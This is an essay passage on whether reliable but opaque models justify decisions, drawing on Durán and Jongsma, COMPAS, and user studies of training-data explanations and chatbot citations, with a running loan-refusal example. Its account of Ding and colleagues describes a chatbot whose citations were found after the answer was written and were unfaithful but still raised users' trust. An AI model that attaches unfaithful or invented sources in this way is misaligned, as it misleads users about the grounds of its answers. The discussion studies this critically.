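Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that people can justifiably believe a model's result without being able to follow its computation. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses has a reliable process behind it, medical staff have good reason to believe the next dose it gives. Durán and Jongsma call this view computational reliabilism and take four indicators of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. Data records can contribute to each:

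| Indicator | What it involves | What data records can add |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing results with known solutions and with experimental data | Whether developers kept the test data separate from the training data, and whom it covers |
| Robustness analysis | Checking whether a result comes from the model's core features or from a poor simplification | The versions and settings needed to repeat the check |
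| History of implementations | Learning from earlier successes and failures | Which version failed, when, and on what data |
| Expert knowledge | Experts' judgement and approval | Who approved the system, and what evidence they had |

Provenance matters here because a system that is reliable in one place may not be reliable in another. Durán and Jongsma point out that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen. A doctor who knows only that a system passed its tests cannot tell whether the test patients resembled the patient being treated.

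Part of Durán and Jongsma's argument is against transparency. They say a program meant to reveal how a black box works only moves the problem, because it may itself be opaque. This is a reasonable objection to an imitation model, but not to Rudin's three rules, which need no second program to explain them. Durán and Jongsma are also not entirely consistent, since they say their approach does not require transparency but later describe transparency as "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability.

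They do not think a reliable result is enough to justify acting on it. In their example, an algorithm detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. To keep the baby safe, one doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both may believe the algorithm. The choice depends on values and on the particular patient, so doctors still have to interpret the result and discuss the options.

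In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of this compelling but "still see reasons for fear". They focus on the difference between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma list as one of their critics' main worries that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

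Reliability is also a limited guide to decisions about one person, because it is an average. Suppose a model is right about 950 of 1,000 applicants, but 30 of its 50 mistakes are about the 100 who are self-employed. It is then right 95 per cent of the time overall but only 70 per cent of the time for self-employed applicants. Testing each group separately would show this difference, but not which 30 self-employed applicants have good grounds for complaint.

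Equally reliable models can also give different answers about the same person, as Singh and Castillo's models of prisoners in Catalonia sometimes did. Accuracy alone doesn't justify making that person accept one answer over another.

Testing is even harder in lending. A hospital can often follow up with a patient whom a model classified as healthy and find out whether the model was right. A bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because it didn't make the loan. It can measure how often approved borrowers default, but it has much less evidence about its refusals, which are the decisions people are most likely to challenge.

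### Why challenging a decision requires reasons

The argument from contestability is that people should be able to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. To do so effectively, they need to know the reasons for a decision so they can identify what is wrong with it, such as a factual error, an improper factor or a relevant circumstance that was ignored. Evidence that the system is usually right does not supply those reasons, so people should be given them even when the system is very reliable.

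According to Rudin, the COMPAS score leaves out a relevant circumstance, the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to combine the score with that information themselves, and many may not know this. A defendant's lawyer who knew what the score covered could argue that it overstated or understated the risk, without disputing its average accuracy.

People can challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. A loan applicant can correct an error and ask the bank to run the model again, or ask for a person to review the case. Provenance makes the first remedy much easier, but both work poorly when the data is correct. An applicant refused because of their postcode would find nothing to correct in the file, and a reviewer who did not know that the postcode was the reason might refuse them again.

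Durán and Jongsma cite another objection, that critics demand more from machines than from people. Doctors and loan officers also make decisions they can't fully explain, and they may invent reasons afterwards. This objection is strong against demanding a complete account of a model's computation, but weaker against demanding the main reasons, which a bank could reasonably require from its officers too. A model is also easier to test than an officer, because the bank can change one fact, keep the others the same, and repeat the decision without the first attempt affecting the second.

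Some critics of explainability accept part of the argument for it. Babic and colleagues, quoted by the health-care journalist Pearson, consider the enthusiasm for explainability in health care "likely overstated". But they say that in some contexts people may prefer to give up some accuracy as "the price we pay for procedural fairness".

Their concession fits lending better than diagnosis. A patient and a doctor both want the diagnosis to be right, so the patient may prefer the most accurate system even if nobody can explain it. A bank wants to avoid losses, and it may do well on average while treating some good borrowers unfairly, so an applicant has less reason to accept accuracy in place of an explanation. The explanation must give the true reasons in a form the applicant can use, with a way to get the decision changed if those reasons are bad, but it need not trace the model's internals.

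### What people do with records and citations

Werder and colleagues argue on conceptual grounds that data provenance can improve the fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability of AI, and thereby increase trust. Studies with users need to test separately whether records make people trust a system, help them judge when it is right, and help them challenge it.

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, studied how people respond to information about training data. They wrote short questions and answers about how developers had collected a dataset, whom it covered, its recommended uses and its known problems. Twenty-seven participants, including nine with machine-learning experience, read these for four imaginary systems. Two systems, for bail decisions and facial expression recognition, had training data with obvious faults, such as small samples and unequal numbers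 of men and women. The other two, for university admissions and speaker identification, had fairly balanced data.

The median trust score was 26.5 for the systems with faulty data and 31 for the others, on a scale from 6 to 42. The median fairness scores were 17.5 and 22.5, on a scale from 4 to 28. All 27 participants said the explanations had affected their trust, and five trusted the systems more just because they had been given an explanation.

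These results suggest that people notice problems in training data, but the study's design leaves some doubt. The faulty data always belonged to the same two systems, and people may distrust automated bail decisions regardless of the data. The study also lacked a group without explanations. Anik and Bunt acknowledge that they relied on participants' self-reports and that the decisions had no real consequences for participants.

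A data record can encourage an unsupported conclusion. One participant with machine-learning experience imagined being refused a university place and finding that only 1 per cent of the training data came from people from India. The participant thought this might explain the refusal. The figure is a good reason to test the system on Indian applicants, but it does not show why the model refused any of them. Six of the 27 participants said the explanations were not enough to judge fairness, and three of those six, all with machine-learning experience, wanted to know which factors had affected the decision.

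*Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2023) proposes studying the harm that explanations of training datasets can do. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of AI for clinical decisions, cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise, which is a reason to expect some harm.

Citations can increase trust in an answer even when they are irrelevant to it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. The links were relevant web pages for some participants and random links from earlier participants' questions for others.

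Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, although relevant citations increased trust more. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8 per cent), and checking meant only moving the mouse over a number to see the web address. When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations.

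Even the relevant citations were unfaithful, because the chatbot wrote its answer first and a search engine then found pages that matched it. Participants had no way to know this, so their trust rose in response to documents that had played no part in producing the answer.

A larger, preregistered experiment with a representative sample of Americans also found that links and citations raised trust in AI search results, even when those links and citations were wrong or invented. Sohn (2025) distinguishes the effect of having any citation from that of having a relevant one, and notes that trust falls sharply when users check a source and find that it does not support the answer.

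There is much less evidence about provenance records of the kind a bank would keep. Huynh and colleagues had not tested their loan explanations on applicants when they published them. Kalo and Guha built a chatbot that answers questions from provenance records, but tested it on language models simulating six kinds of user, such as a "curious citizen" and a "data skeptic". Another language model graded the conversations, giving the chatbot average scores of 4.2 to 5 out of 5 for correctness and fidelity, but only 3.4 to 4 for transparency. In one conversation, the chatbot's answer described how a system had learned to classify actors as Oscar winners, and noted that its records didn't cover actors who had won for something other than acting. The answer is sensible, but the scores do not show that real people would understand such answers or use them well.

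| Study | Participants | Trust | Accuracy of their judgement | Ability to challenge a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anik and Bunt | 27 people | Measured by questionnaire and interview | Not measured | Not measured |
| Ding and colleagues | 303 people | Measured by rating | Not measured | Not measured |
| Kalo and Guha | Six simulated users | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Higher trust is a poor substitute for the two missing measures. If the bank added a list of data sources to every refusal letter, applicants might find the letters more convincing and make fewer complaints, including fewer justified ones. A better trial would include refusals that the researchers knew to be wrong. One group of applicants would receive the data records, another the main reasons, a third both and a fourth neither. The researchers could count how many in each group recognised a wrong refusal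 and got it reversed.

### What the applicant, the auditor and the engineer need

*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) notes that end-users need to understand a model to make informed decisions, while developers need to understand it to build reliable models with limited bias. The refused loan involves both needs, as well as those of an auditor:

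| Person | What they need to find out | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Whether the facts are right, what counted most, and what would change the result | The data and its source, the main reasons, and a tested counterfactual |
| Bank's auditor | Whether the system works for different groups and whether the letters are true | Dataset documentation, test results by group, run logs, and access to the model |
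| Engineer | What caused a fault and whether a repair worked | Data lineage, influential training examples, and tests of the model's components |

Suppose the letter gives a short credit history as the main reason. The applicant has had a credit card for 12 years, but the agency's file goes back only two. The applicant can use the reason to work out which part of the file to check, and the provenance record to identify the agency that made the mistake. Once the agency corrects the file, the bank can run the model again. The applicant needs both the reason and the record, but doesn't need a graph of the model's features.

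The auditor has to judge thousands of letters, so one convincing explanation is not much help. For a sample of refusals that cite a short credit history, the auditor could lengthen the history, leave everything else the same, and run the model again. If the scores hardly change, the stated reason is probably wrong. The auditor could do this without understanding the model's internals. However, the test would need realistic values, and a combination of factors might hide the effect of any one.

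If the auditor finds that postcode matters more than credit history, the engineer has to find out why. In a readable model, the engineer could see the weight on postcode, look for the past loan records that produced it, and check whether a faulty transformation had altered them. If the bank's language-model agent had made the recommendation, the engineer might also have to test its internal components. Without those tests, the engineer could remove the postcode from the agent's input but leave the agent inferring the same information from a branch name in the file.
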